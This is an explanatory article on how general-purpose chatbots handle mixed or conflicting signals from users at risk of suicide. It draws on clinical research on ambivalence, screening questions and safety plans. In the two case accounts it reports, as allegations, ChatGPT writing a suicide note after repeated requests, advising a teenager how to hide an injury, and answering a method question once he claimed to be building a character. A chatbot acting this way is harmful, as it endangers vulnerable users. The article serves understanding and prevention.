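# How AI systems should respond to ambivalent or conflicting signals from users at risk

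## Mixed signals in conversations about risk

Some users of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write about wanting to die, but they do not always say so clearly or consistently. A person may write that she wants to kill herself and ask, in the same message, how to feel better. Another may describe despair at midnight and ask for a recipe the next morning. The companies that build these systems have to decide whether the software should carry on with the request, ask a question, show a crisis line number or bring in a person when a user's messages conflict. Doing too little can leave someone alone in danger, while doing too much can humiliate a person who was only tired or discourage a person in real danger from mentioning it again.

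People use these chatbots as health care, although companies do not market them that way and regulators do not treat them that way. The NPR story *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (MPR News, 2026) cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey in which three in ten American adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Similar difficulties arise with eating disorders, abusive relationships and delusions. Suicide has the most evidence and clinical guidance, so it is the natural place to start.

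### Four meanings of "mixed signals"

The phrase covers at least four situations, and a reply that suits one of them can go wrong in another.

Someone who writes "I want it to be over, but I keep hoping somebody will talk me out of it" is clearly expressing two opposed wishes that she holds at the same time. This ambivalence is common among people who attempt suicide. Asking her which wish she really means would be a mistake, because it would pressure her to give one up, and she might give up the hope. She needs a reply that takes the danger seriously and leaves room for her wish to be talked out of it.

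A message is ambiguous when its wording doesn't show what the user means, even if her own state of mind is settled. "I can't do this any more" could come from a woman who has decided to resign on Monday or from one who is thinking of suicide. A plain question helps in this case because the user knows what she meant. Guessing is worse, because a crisis message would seem absurd to the first woman, and tips on writing a resignation letter could be disastrous for the second.

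A third situation is change over time, which shows up only across several messages. A man writes on Sunday night that he has been thinking about killing himself, and on Monday he says "ignore all that" and asks for help with a spreadsheet. He may well mean it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held in March 2026, notes that people can move toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation. It also reports that many people conceal suicidal thoughts because they fear being hospitalized against their will, and a man with that fear might take back what he had let slip. Either way, the AI should help with the spreadsheet, but it should also take Sunday's message into account and ask how he is doing, without accusing him of hiding something.

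In the last situation the frame conflicts with the content. The speaker wraps the subject in a joke or a short story, or writes "Asking for a friend: how do you tell your family you don't want to be here?" Asking directly about the speaker helps less here than with an ambiguous message, because the speaker has already implied that the question isn't about them. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described how, while actively thinking of suicide, he told a chatbot that he was not suicidal and that his question was for research. Most people who say they are writing a novel presumably are, so treating every frame as a lie would insult many users. It makes more sense to consider how the answer would affect someone at risk. Advice on talking to one's family is harmless whoever is asking, while practical detail about a way to die is dangerous however the question is framed.

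Messages often belong to more than one of these groups. A joke can hide an ambivalent wish, and "ignore all that" is ambiguous.

### Clinical terms

In everyday speech, "suicidal" covers several conditions that clinicians distinguish. Saltz and Leibowicz place them on a spectrum. Self-injury without suicidal intent is at one end, where a person hurts herself to relieve acute emotional pain. It often occurs alongside suicidal thoughts and is associated with a higher risk of later suicide. But the evidence suggests that it is a distinct behaviour, and it is a mistake to reply as if the person wants to die.

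Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead ("I'd be happy not to wake up") and active when they think of killing themselves. A plan is a decision about how or when, and intent is the resolve to act. A person may have a plan but not mean to carry it out, or may be resolved to act without having a plan. Preparations are further along the spectrum, followed by an attempt.

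The term "imminent risk", by contrast, names a judgement that a person is likely to attempt suicide very soon unless somebody intervenes. Clinicians base it on what the person says, her circumstances and her history. Past attempts and past self-injury are the strongest predictors, but most AI systems have no access to that history. Even with it, the judgement is a poor predictor. Saltz and Leibowicz cite Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some clinicians therefore doubt that people should be labelled by risk level at all, since a person labelled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts she never voiced.

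### How many users are concerned

The most widely cited figures come from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week, or about one in 670, have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It also estimated that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent".

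One of these figures counts people and the other counts messages. The figure for people is also narrower, because it includes only explicit signs of planning or intent. A user who hints at a wish to be dead might add to the message count without being included in the 0.15%. This distinction is easily lost. Heise online's *ChatGPT*, a German news article about the post, reports the 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations rather than of people.

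OpenAI calls the numbers an "initial analysis" and warns that they may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. The main difficulty is that these conversations are rare. A detector has to trade precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real cases) against recall (the share of real cases it finds), and OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. The company compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand, it will flag about ten healthy people for every sick one. The post gives neither precision nor recall for the count itself, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.15% is more likely too high or too low. OpenAI published similar estimates for possible psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) and for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT (0.15%). Some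 users fall into more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

A small share of a very large user base is still many people. Heise online calculated 1.2 million from 800 million weekly users, and in August 2026 MPR News put the figure at over 1.35 million, based on 900 million. The newer estimate applies the October 2025 percentage to a larger user base and assumes that the share has stayed the same. OpenAI did not count how many of these people gave mixed signals.

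### Two cases

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and had recently left a job as a public health policy analyst when she died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with ChatGPT, which her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared with NPR. Most of them were ordinary. According to MPR News, Rottenberg looked up recipes, had her CV edited and collected names for a puppy. She had also used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. She asked Harry for a morning routine because she wanted "to wake up feeling emotionally regulated", and she told it that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her healing.

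In that last message, she expresses ambivalence by describing her thoughts of dying as an obstacle to getting well. ChatGPT praised her courage and listed steps including professional help, a safety plan and 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Nobody knows whether she contacted the lifeline. ChatGPT refused her first two requests for a suicide note but wrote one after the third. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first and asked what they had been like that day.

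The signals also differed by listener. Rottenberg's parents saw sleeplessness and worry about finding work, and later heard the word depression. Her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Reiley believes that the people around her daughter would have learned more about her distress without the chatbot. That is plausible but untestable, and it is equally possible that Rottenberg would have told no one. OpenAI has since added Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can notify someone the user has named in advance.

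Adam Raine died in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August with their *Complaint* (2025). The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, give a fuller account in the *First Amended Complaint*. Everything in it is allegation, and the lawyers chose the excerpts, often with gaps, from what they describe as thousands of chats.

Adam's messages, as the lawyers quote them, are mixed from the start. He wrote that he found life meaningless but lived for his family, and that he never acted on his intrusive thoughts but found it "calming" that suicide was possible. In March 2025 he asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, and wrote that he often fantasised about killing himself but still held on to "a little hope". ChatGPT told him, among other things, that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. That remark describes ambivalence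 well, but the family argues that ChatGPT's later responses did not fit it.

Later that month, after a suicide attempt, Adam sent a photograph of a visible injury and asked, "will anyone notice this?" The question could mean that he feared someone would notice or that he hoped someone would. According to the complaint, ChatGPT responded to the fear and suggested how to hide the mark. Adam then went to his mother, tried to let her see it, and was unhappy when she did not comment. Three days later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. The family alleges that ChatGPT urged him not to.

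In two other exchanges, Adam presented signs of risk as harmless. When ChatGPT at first resisted a question about a method, he said that he was building a character, and the family alleges that it then answered in detail. Shortly before, ChatGPT had itself mentioned fiction as a possible reason for such questions. In April he reported a serious injury with a "lol" and, when ChatGPT replied with first-aid advice, told it to shut up because the injury was nothing much. The lawyers say that ChatGPT backed down and began discussing his depression instead of insisting on emergency help.

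OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its argument that any harm resulted, in whole or in part, from Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026, before any court had decided the matter, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted a petition, which the Raines had opposed, to coordinate their case with eleven others against OpenAI (*Order Re*, 2026). He also paused all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge was in place. The order covers how the courts will handle the lawsuits, not whether the allegations are true. California's Judicial Council has since centralised the proceeding in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. By August 2026 it had grown to 19 lawsuits, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*.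 Both organisations act for plaintiffs.

### Dana

Readers know the outcome in both cases, which makes the worrying reading of every message look obvious. An invented conversation avoids that. Dana, an adult, sends five messages to a general-purpose chatbot over about half an hour one evening. Each message has an innocent reading and a worrying one.

| Dana's message | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
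|---|---|---|
| She is exhausted, and everyone would be better off without her. | She has had a terrible week and feels that she is letting people down. | She wishes to be dead (passive ideation) and believes that she is a burden. |
| "Ha, at least they'd save on birthday presents." | Dark humour is how she talks, and she is embarrassed at having sounded so dramatic. | She meant it, and the joke lets her see how the listener reacts before she says more. |
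| Her sister is visiting on Saturday. | She has company coming and something to look forward to. | She dreads being a burden to her sister, or thinks of the visit as a goodbye. |
| Can the chatbot help her find a new home for her dog? | She is moving, or she is too worn out to look after an animal. | She is making arrangements for after her death. |
| "Forget it, I'm fine." | She needed to complain, and now she feels better. | She regrets having spoken, or fears what the chatbot might do about it. |

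The opening message is ambiguous, but more concerning than most ambiguous remarks. Saltz and Leibowicz list feeling like a burden among the implicit signs of suicidal thinking, and describe a theory in which this feeling can lead to a desire for suicide when combined with feeling cut off from others. The joking frame of the birthday remark conflicts with its content. "Forget it, I'm fine" is a change over time. It is harder to say whether Dana is ambivalent. She might want to be there for her sister's visit, which would then be a reason to live, but she mentions it without comment.

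The request about the dog shows how much the order of messages matters. On its own, it is a routine question, and a chatbot that responded with a crisis line would look ridiculous. Twenty minutes after "everyone would be better off without me", it is much harder to read as routine, although someone having a bad week may also be moving house. Entries from both columns can be true at once. Dana may be giving up the dog because her new landlord forbids pets, and she may also have meant every word of her first message.

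She has not said that she is thinking of killing herself. She has mentioned no plan or intent, and nobody has asked her about either. The chatbot has no information about whether she has attempted suicide before, whether she is alone tonight, or whether her sister knows how she feels.

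## Ambivalence in suicidal crises and how clinicians respond to it

Clinicians who treat suicidal patients expect most of them to want both to live and to die during the same crisis. *Ambivalence model of suicidality* (Teismann, Britton and Forkmann, 2024) quotes the psychologist Edwin Shneidman, a founder of modern suicide research, who called ambivalence a state "that occurs in almost every case of suicide". Sophie Rottenberg, who asked for a morning routine while having thoughts of suicide, fits that description.

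Shneidman was reporting a clinical impression. Researchers have since tried to measure ambivalence, and therapists have developed ways of talking to patients that are based on it. There is less research than the general agreement about ambivalence would suggest.

### Two wishes, measured separately

Ambivalence suggests that the wish to live and the wish to die are separate, though people often picture them as opposite ends of a single line. If they were, any sign of hope would mean less danger. But a mother may badly want to die because she is in unbearable pain and also badly want to live because of her daughter. Relief from the pain would weaken her wish to die without changing her wish to live, and a quarrel with her daughter could weaken her wish to live without making the pain worse.

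In 1977 Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck asked 106 patients hospitalized after a suicide attempt about their wish to live and, separately, their wish to die. Half gave ambivalent answers. Patients whose wish to die was stronger than their wish to live had been more intent on dying when they made the attempt. But Kovacs and Beck asked only about a past attempt, so they could not tell whether the balance between the two wishes predicts future risk.

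Brown and colleagues (2005), in *The Internal Struggle*, looked at exactly that. They followed 5,814 psychiatric outpatients whom a University of Pennsylvania clinic had evaluated between 1975 and 1995. At the first interview a clinician rated each wish as absent (0), weak (1) or moderate to strong (2). The researchers then subtracted the wish to live from the wish to die, which gives these scores:

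| | No wish to die | Weak wish to die | Moderate to strong wish to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No wish to live** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Weak wish to live** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Moderate to strong wish to live** | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Death records showed that 44 of the patients (0.8%) died by suicide over a median follow-up of ten years. Patients who scored 1 or more died by suicide at 2.7 times the rate of the others. For those with the top score of 2, who had a clear wish to die and no wish to live, the rate was 6.5 times as high. That last figure is imprecise because there were so few deaths, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 14.6. The top score still predicted suicide after the researchers adjusted for age, unemployment, depression, bipolar disorder, earlier attempts and earlier stays in a psychiatric hospital. Once they accounted for the balance of the two wishes, a longer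 questionnaire about suicidal thoughts no longer helped predict suicide. The score was not associated with deaths from natural causes, which makes it less likely that high scores simply reflected poor health.

This is good evidence that the wish to live matters in its own right, but much weaker evidence about any one patient on a given evening. The patients who died did so an average of four years after the interview, and even at a rate six times higher than 0.8%, the great majority of people with the top score did not die by suicide. Most of the patients were also white and well educated, as Brown and colleagues point out.

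The arithmetic also has a weakness. Three cells of the table contain a zero, so a patient with strong wishes both to live and to die gets the same score as a patient with neither wish. Newer research can have the same problem. *Digital phenotypes of real-time suicidal ideation* asked people four times a day for three weeks to rate their desire to live and their desire to die, each from 0 to 10. It then reversed the first rating and averaged it with the second, so someone who answers 10 to both questions scores 5, as does someone who answers 0 to both.

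Researchers have used the word "ambivalence" both for being torn between living and dying and for not caring much either way. In *Strategies to Stay Alive*, Scarth, Bering and colleagues (2021) interviewed 17 Americans who had experienced suicidal thoughts or attempts. They used the word for times when participants were neither acutely suicidal nor much invested in staying alive, which is closer to indifference than to conflict. Some participants had made attempts in this state and looked back on them as a kind of game. Scarth and colleagues concluded that the state was less exhausting than fighting off constant thoughts of suicide but no safer. In *Ambivalence About Living and the Risk for Future Suicide Attempts*, Naherniak, Bhaskaran and colleagues (2019) used the term for a type of suicidal ideation that they contrasted with an active desire for death. A user who writes "I don't care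 either way" is therefore in a different state from one who writes that she is being torn apart, but neither message is a sign that the user is safe.

### The ambivalence model of suicidality

Most theories of suicide try to explain what pushes a person toward it. Teismann, Britton and Forkmann argue that these theories pay little attention to what holds a person back, and their ambivalence model of suicidality (ABS) focuses on both. They offer it to therapists as a working description and do not claim it can predict who will attempt suicide.

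The model begins with an uncertainty phase. A separation, a debt, an illness or a mental disorder has brought suicide to mind, and the person argues with herself about it. In one survey that Teismann and colleagues cite, 94% of suicidal respondents said they had debated with themselves this way at some time. Typical reasons for dying are the feeling of being a burden, of belonging nowhere, of being trapped, or of pain that will never stop. Reasons for living might be a husband, a plan for next year or the pleasure of swimming. People also have reasons for not dying, chiefly fear of pain and fear of surviving with a disability. Someone held back only by fear may have no wish to live at all, so "I'd never dare" is weaker evidence of hope than it may seem.

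This phase of ambivalence can last for minutes or years. It is better than a settled wish to die, but Teismann and colleagues consider it a strain in itself, because going back and forth can disrupt a person's sleep and keep suicide constantly on their mind. They advise therapists to explore both sides in detail, acknowledging the reasons for dying with sympathy and trying to make the reasons for living feel real again. Therapists can also learn from the reasons for dying what needs treatment. A man who is suicidal because of debt needs a debt adviser as well as a therapist, and someone who feels like a burden may need different help from someone who feels trapped.

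In the model, a decision to die starts the transition phase, which is equivalent to imminent risk. Nobody can predict whether or when a person will make this decision. They may make it without resolving their ambivalence, because they may no longer be aware of their doubts. The phase is usually short. In studies of people who survived an attempt, up to 48% said they had acted less than ten minutes after deciding. The person's attention narrows to death, and they may look blank instead of upset, which a chatbot reading text could hardly notice.

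Macintyre, Mansell and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts*, suggest why the doubts might disappear. They describe a suicidal crisis as the result of a long conflict between personal goals. Their example is a 17-year-old who wanted to go to university but also wanted to keep her friends, who were pressing her to take drugs. They argue that during the crisis, a person sees suicide as a way to regain control and is no longer aware of what it would do to everything else she cares about. They offer this as a hypothesis for future research. If it is correct, she still has her reasons for living, and another person may be able to help her become aware of them again.

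Because the transition phase is so short, most of the advice concerns what to do before it. Therapists help patients keep dangerous things out of reach, write a safety plan, practise ways of getting through strong emotions, and fill a "hope box" with reminders of their reasons to live. Teismann and colleagues report that the phase often ends by chance, such as when a phone rings or a stranger says something. Anyone who meets a person in this phase should be calm and respectful and offer to talk. They should turn gently to the person's mixed feelings only later, if the conversation continues. Someone who seems badly cut off from their surroundings may need a firmer approach.

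Ambivalence can return even in the action phase, the attempt itself. In one study, half of those who had attempted suicide said they were still ambivalent during the attempt. Some people stop at the last moment, and *Aborted Suicide Attempts* proposes a separate category for those who intended to kill themselves, changed their minds immediately before the act and were not injured. Figures collected by Teismann and colleagues show that after an attempt, 36% to 43% of survivors felt ambivalent about being alive, 35% were glad to be alive and 14% to 22% regretted it. A relative or chatbot that assumes survivors are grateful would therefore be wrong about many of them.

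The model does not fit everyone. Teismann and colleagues cite a study in which 17% of people who had attempted suicide said they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. These people would have had no uncertainty phase and, presumably, nothing to tell anyone in advance.

### Fifteen interviews in Iran

Qaderi-Bagajan, Asgari and colleagues (2026) describe *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* as the first qualitative study of the model. In early 2025, clinicians at a psychiatric hospital in Sanandaj interviewed nine women and six men who had attempted suicide in the previous three months.

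Much of what the patients said fits the model. Thirteen of the fifteen described an inner conflict before the attempt, which one of them compared to "two people arguing inside my head". Twelve said the decision had come suddenly. A patient who remembered feeling conflicted that day said her doubts had gone quiet, "not resolved, just … silenced", which is very close to the model's description of the transition phase. Seven were still ambivalent during the attempt, and ten were ambivalent afterwards.

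Other assumptions of the model had less support. No patient said that ambivalence had made their suicidal thoughts worse, and only six mentioned exhaustion from going back and forth. Five reported numbness or detachment around the time of the attempt. Eleven remembered feeling anxious, sad and stressed once they had decided, while two remembered feeling relieved. Two patients described no ambivalence about suicide, and one of them said that he had not wanted to die and had meant to frighten his wife.

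Patients in the interviews also stayed alive for their children and parents, yet named conflict with their families and spouses as a main reason for dying. Some women spoke of the shame of divorce or of depending financially on an abusive husband. Some men felt that they had failed to earn enough or to become the man their father expected. A mention of family, such as Dana's remark that her sister is coming on Saturday, may therefore point to a reason to live, a reason to die or both.

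This support is modest. Teismann is one of the authors, and the researchers sorted the patients' statements into categories taken in advance from the model. They could and did find statements that contradicted the model this way, but they were unlikely to find a different theory that explained the interviews better.

### What young people text to a helpline

Van Wyk and Gibson (2022), in *An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, studied what people wrote during the crisis itself, whereas the patients in Sanandaj were looking back. This makes their material the closest to what a chatbot receives. Youthline, a New Zealand service for people aged 12 to 24, gave them its 200 most recent text conversations containing the word "suicide". They kept the 125 in which the young person was clearly suicidal at the time. The conversations averaged 47 messages.

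Many of the clients described the conflict themselves. "I want to leave this world. But I don't want to die," one wrote. A counsellor asked another client whether death seemed the better option or whether they wanted the pain to stop, and the client said both. Clients also showed ambivalence less directly, often answering "maybe", "probably" or "not yet" when asked whether they had a plan or would act on their thoughts. Teismann and colleagues also list "maybe" and "not now" as signs of ambivalence in people who don't express it openly. A detector that looks only for statements about suicide could easily overlook such words, which signal ambivalence only in context.

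The clients' suicidal feelings also rose and fell quickly, and some of the strongest statements came from people who had lived with such thoughts for years. One wrote, "I want to kill myself. Which is kind of normal for me." Another explained that in an outburst they would cry and say things without ever intending to act. For many clients, talking about suicide was a way of telling someone how bad things were.

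Van Wyk and Gibson excluded ten conversations because it was unclear whether the client was suicidal and the counsellor had not asked. This suggests that trained volunteers on a crisis service sometimes do not follow up on ambiguous messages. The sample is also biased. Everyone in it had contacted a helpline, so it is bound to contain many people who wanted help, and searching for the word "suicide" would have missed anyone who only hinted at it.

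### How far to trust this evidence

Nearly everything researchers know about ambivalence during an attempt comes from survivors. According to *Aborted Suicide Attempts*, most people who die by suicide die on their first attempt (75% in one sample), so researchers could not have interviewed them about an earlier one. These people may have been less ambivalent than the survivors. Qaderi-Bagajan and colleagues concede that people who die may also decide less suddenly. The interviews therefore cannot support Shneidman's claim about "almost every case."

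Memory and shame can also distort survivors' accounts. A survivor who is now glad to be alive may remember more doubt than she felt, while one who is ashamed may say that the attempt happened in a moment because that sounds less deliberate. The wording of the question also affects the answers. In the survey that produced the 94% figure, researchers asked people about an internal debate, which is easy to say yes to. When Galasiński and Ziółkowska (2024) interviewed 22 patients in hospital after an attempt for *The end of ambivalence*, only 11 mentioned ambivalence unprompted. Both figures may be accurate, because perhaps many people recognise the conflict when someone describes it to them but would not have mentioned it themselves.

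*The forever decision* (2024) reports interviews with 27 Dutch adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. Most had first had suicidal thoughts as teenagers, and most had made plans and preparations long before the attempt. The median time since choosing a method was six years. These findings can be consistent with accounts of deciding in ten minutes or less, because a person can carry a plan for years and decide to use it within minutes. A patient who calls the decision sudden may be thinking only of those minutes. This matters for a listener because someone with an old plan can move quickly from talking about a bad week to being in danger.

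Some studies do not rely on distant memories. For *Can CCTV identify people …*, researchers watched video recordings of people shortly before a suicide attempt and saw possible signs of ambivalence in 45 of them (75%). Some hesitated for a long time, and some began to leave and then turned back. The researchers had to guess what the hesitation meant, since fear can look much like doubt. But the recordings do at least show that survivors have not invented their hesitation afterwards.

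Other researchers send people short questions on their phones several times a day. *The Use of Mobile Assessments for Monitoring Mental Health in Youth*, which collects reviews of this research, cites the finding that suicidal ideation often rises or falls sharply within a few hours. In a study that Teismann and colleagues describe, patients answered questions ten times a day for a week, and 36% of the variation in active ideation came from changes within the same person, with the rest coming from differences between people. Tucker, Gerner and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Measurement of Suicidal Desire*, therefore developed a questionnaire that distinguishes suicidal desire that fluctuates from desire that hardly changes. So a user who is desperate at midnight and cheerful at nine may have described her state accurately both times.

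The evidence makes it likely that many suicidal people, and probably most, are ambivalent at some point. It doesn't show that all of them are, or that a particular person is still ambivalent at a given moment.

### Asking directly

When a remark is unclear, clinicians first ask about it. Many people hesitate to ask because they fear the question might put the idea of suicide into someone's head. In a 2015 survey cited in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* (Nugent, Ballard and Park, 2019), 65% of ethics committee members worried that research on suicide could increase participants' risk.

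Studies have not found that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* summarises a randomised trial of suicide screening in schools by Madelyn Gould and colleagues. Students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts afterwards than students who had not seen the questions. Those with depression, substance use or an earlier attempt did not become more suicidal than similar students in the control group, and by this account they were less distressed. Nugent, Ballard and Park say that talking about suicide with patients often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts, and they mention a study of patients with bipolar disorder in which 17 of 20 did not find the subject distressing.

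The fear that a single, considerate question will cause harm therefore has little support. However, the students and patients in these studies were answering researchers and clinicians who could arrange help. The results do not show whether a chatbot can safely ask the same user the question every evening, or what happens if a user says yes and the software can offer only a phone number.

Questions about suicide need careful wording. Earlier research had found that the way doctors ask a question biases patients' answers, and *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* used recordings of clinical visits to test whether patients are more likely to answer "no" when the question is worded negatively. Someone asked "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" can tell that the speaker hopes for a "no", while "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?"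 doesn't suggest a preferred answer. In Dana's case, a chatbot might say that people who feel others would be better off without them sometimes think about suicide, and ask whether she has been having thoughts like that.

### The order of the Columbia questions

Many hospitals and schools screen for suicide risk with the short version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which has six questions in a fixed order. The interviewer first asks about passive ideation, meaning whether the person has wished to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up, and then whether she has had actual thoughts of killing herself. If she has, the interviewer asks whether she has thought about how, whether she has had some intention of acting, and whether she has worked out the details of a plan and intends to carry it out. If she hasn't, the interviewer skips these three questions. Everyone is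 asked the last question, which is whether they have ever done anything, or prepared to do anything, to end their life. If the answer is yes, the interviewer follows up about the past three months.

This order puts the least alarming question first, and a person who only wishes she could sleep for a year does not have to discuss a plan she doesn't have. Asking everyone about past behaviour brings out the history that a chatbot usually lacks. Dana's first message comes close to answering the first question, and nobody has asked her any of the others yet.

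The screening questions do not cover the wish to live, though, so two people with the same answers could have very different scores in Brown and colleagues' table. A "no" to the second question also describes only the period the person had in mind when answering. Scores on such scales are poor predictors of what a person will do. In *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances*, Rudd and Bryan (2022) advise clinicians to use them as a starting point and never to decide on the score alone. Asking questions repeatedly may predict attempts better. FAS Current's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026) reports that researchers who regularly surveyed high-risk people by phone could predict 75% of their suicide attempts in the week before they happened.

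### Rating each wish

Rudd and Bryan suggest a simple way to use the research on the wish to live and the wish to die in a conversation. The clinician asks the patient to rate her wish to die from 1 to 10 and give her reasons for dying. The patient then rates her wish to live on the same scale and gives her reasons for living, or for not killing herself.

Rating the wish to die and the wish to live separately can reveal changes that a single rating would miss. Suppose a patient rates her wish to die at 8 and her wish to live at 7 on Monday, then gives ratings of 8 and 3 on Thursday. A therapist who asked only how suicidal she was might hear "eight" both times and conclude that nothing had changed. With both ratings, he can see that her wish to live has fallen, and he can learn why from the reasons she gives, perhaps a quarrel with the sister who was her main reason for living. Rudd and Bryan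 recommend repeating the ratings during treatment to track such changes.

It is also important that the patient talks about her reasons for dying, and in their script she does so first. A listener who goes straight to the reasons for living can seem unwilling to hear how bad things are. But Teismann and colleagues' warning about brooding applies here, since a person who spends hours every night listing reasons to die may only be rehearsing them. A therapy appointment ends, whereas a chatbot will go on for as long as the user does, so the exercise probably suits a chatbot less well without some limit.

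### Drawing out reasons for living without arguing

Suppose Dana says yes, she has been thinking of suicide, and adds that her sister would be upset. A friend might reply, "Of course she would! Think what it would do to her!" The friend means well, but this leaves Dana to argue the other side. She may answer that her sister would get over it, and so weaken her own reason to live a little.

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that tries to avoid this. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick originally developed it for people with drinking problems, who are often ambivalent too. The therapist asks open questions, repeats back what he has understood and listens for anything the person says in favour of change. He then asks her to say more about that, expecting her own reasons to persuade her better than his. With a suicidal patient, he listens for reasons to stay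 alive. He might say to Dana that things have been so hard that she has thought of dying, and that her sister still matters to her, and then ask what about her sister matters to her. If she says she can't face the visit, he takes note of that and doesn't insist that she should look forward to it.

Teismann and colleagues want the therapist to use a neutral conversational style to explore the patient's debate about whether to live, while openly aiming to resolve it toward living. The first aim is only that the patient stays alive for the time being and accepts some help, without having to declare that she wants to live.

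Teismann and colleagues recommend the approach mainly because it fits their view of ambivalence, which is weaker support than a trial showing fewer suicide attempts. Some evidence about tone comes from people who met ambulance staff during a suicidal crisis. In *Navigating oneself through the eyes of the other*, they described both wanting and not wanting to go with the staff, and condescending or judgemental remarks strengthened their idea that death was the way out. When a person's wishes to live and to die are close in strength, the tone of a reply may matter as much as the advice in it.

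### Writing a safety plan

A safety plan is a short written list of what to do when suicidal thoughts become strong. Gregory Brown, who led the Pennsylvania study, devised the best-known version with the psychologist Barbara Stanley. The patient first lists her own warning signs, such as lying awake or no longer answering messages. Then she lists things she can do alone to cope, people and places that distract her, people she can ask for help, and professionals or crisis lines. The last step is to limit her access to anything she might use to harm herself. She moves down the list if the earlier steps don't help, but in an emergency she can go straight to the professionals.

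Writing the plan before the crisis makes sense if the transition phase lasts only minutes for many people. A person who can think only about death cannot come up with a list of friends to call, so she writes the list while she can still see reasons both to live and to die. The plan does not require her to stop being ambivalent.

Clinicians write the safety plan with the patient, in her words, and check whether she will use it. Rudd and Bryan ask her to rate from 1 to 10 how likely she is to do what they have discussed. If the number is low, they ask what might get in the way and change the task until she rates it at least a 6. For example, a patient who would never call her brother at night needs someone else on her list. ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg good advice when it included a safety plan among the steps it recommended, but recommending a plan is very different from writing one with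 her.

Stanley and colleagues tested such plans in 2018 with 1,640 suicidal patients at US veterans' emergency departments. At some hospitals, staff wrote a plan with each patient and telephoned afterwards, while at others patients received the usual care. Over the next six months, about 3% of the first group and 5% of the second showed suicidal behaviour. The difference is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the phone calls may explain part of it. Rudd and Bryan add that a plan which includes the patient's reasons for living may reduce suicidal thoughts faster. None of these patients wrote their plan with a chatbot or received follow-up from one.

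### Reading what a person says

A stated wish to live does not end the risk. Seven of the patients in Sanandaj still had doubts during the attempt but went through with it, and Adam Raine told ChatGPT that he was holding on to "a little hope". When a user mentions something she is looking forward to, a chatbot can ask about it as a reason for living, but her remark doesn't show how strong her wish to die is, because a person can strongly want both to live and to die.

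A stated wish to die is not a settled decision. *Longitudinal Development of Reasons for Living and Dying With Suicide Attempters* reports that roughly 30% of people with suicidal ideation go on to attempt suicide. Many of the young people who texted Youthline had lived with such thoughts for years. Replying as though the person had made up her mind would be inaccurate and might push her to agree. Her ambivalence is a reason to keep talking with her, but whether it also gives others a right to override her wishes is an ethical question that psychology cannot answer. According to *A Psychometric Pilot Study Examining the Functions of Suicidal Communications*, some people talk about suicide to resolve their ambivalence, and earlier research has linked saying nothing to a higher risk. A reply that makes someone regret speaking could therefore do serious harm.

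Clinicians treat a denial with similar care. Rudd and Bryan point out that a patient whose suicidal thoughts return very quickly can still truthfully say she isn't thinking of suicide. They ask when she last had such thoughts and whether they tend to come and go. If she has said one thing on a form and another in the interview, they mention both and ask her to help them understand, which lets her explain without being accused of lying. "Forget it, I'm fine" calls for the same treatment. A chatbot could tell Dana that it is glad if she is feeling better, that what she wrote earlier sounded serious, and that it would like to know whether such thoughts come and go for her. She may say that she was only being dramatic, or that the thoughts come every night.

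A chatbot should also ask Dana why her dog needs a new home and how she feels about letting it go. One person whom Scarth and colleagues interviewed said that her cats were among her main reasons for living, because nobody would keep them together if she died. She had learned to go to hospital when she began planning how to give away her things and noticed that she no longer cared what happened to the cats. If Dana's dog has been what gets her out of bed, giving it away could remove a reason for living, or show that it has already stopped feeling like one.

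## How AI systems recognise risk across a conversation

When Dana asks for help finding her dog a new home, more than one piece of software may process her request. The chat model, which writes the reply, receives the request along with the conversation so far and standing instructions from the company. It can therefore connect the request with her remark, twenty minutes earlier, that everyone would be better off without her. It will do so reliably only if it has learned in training that such a remark changes what a later request may mean.

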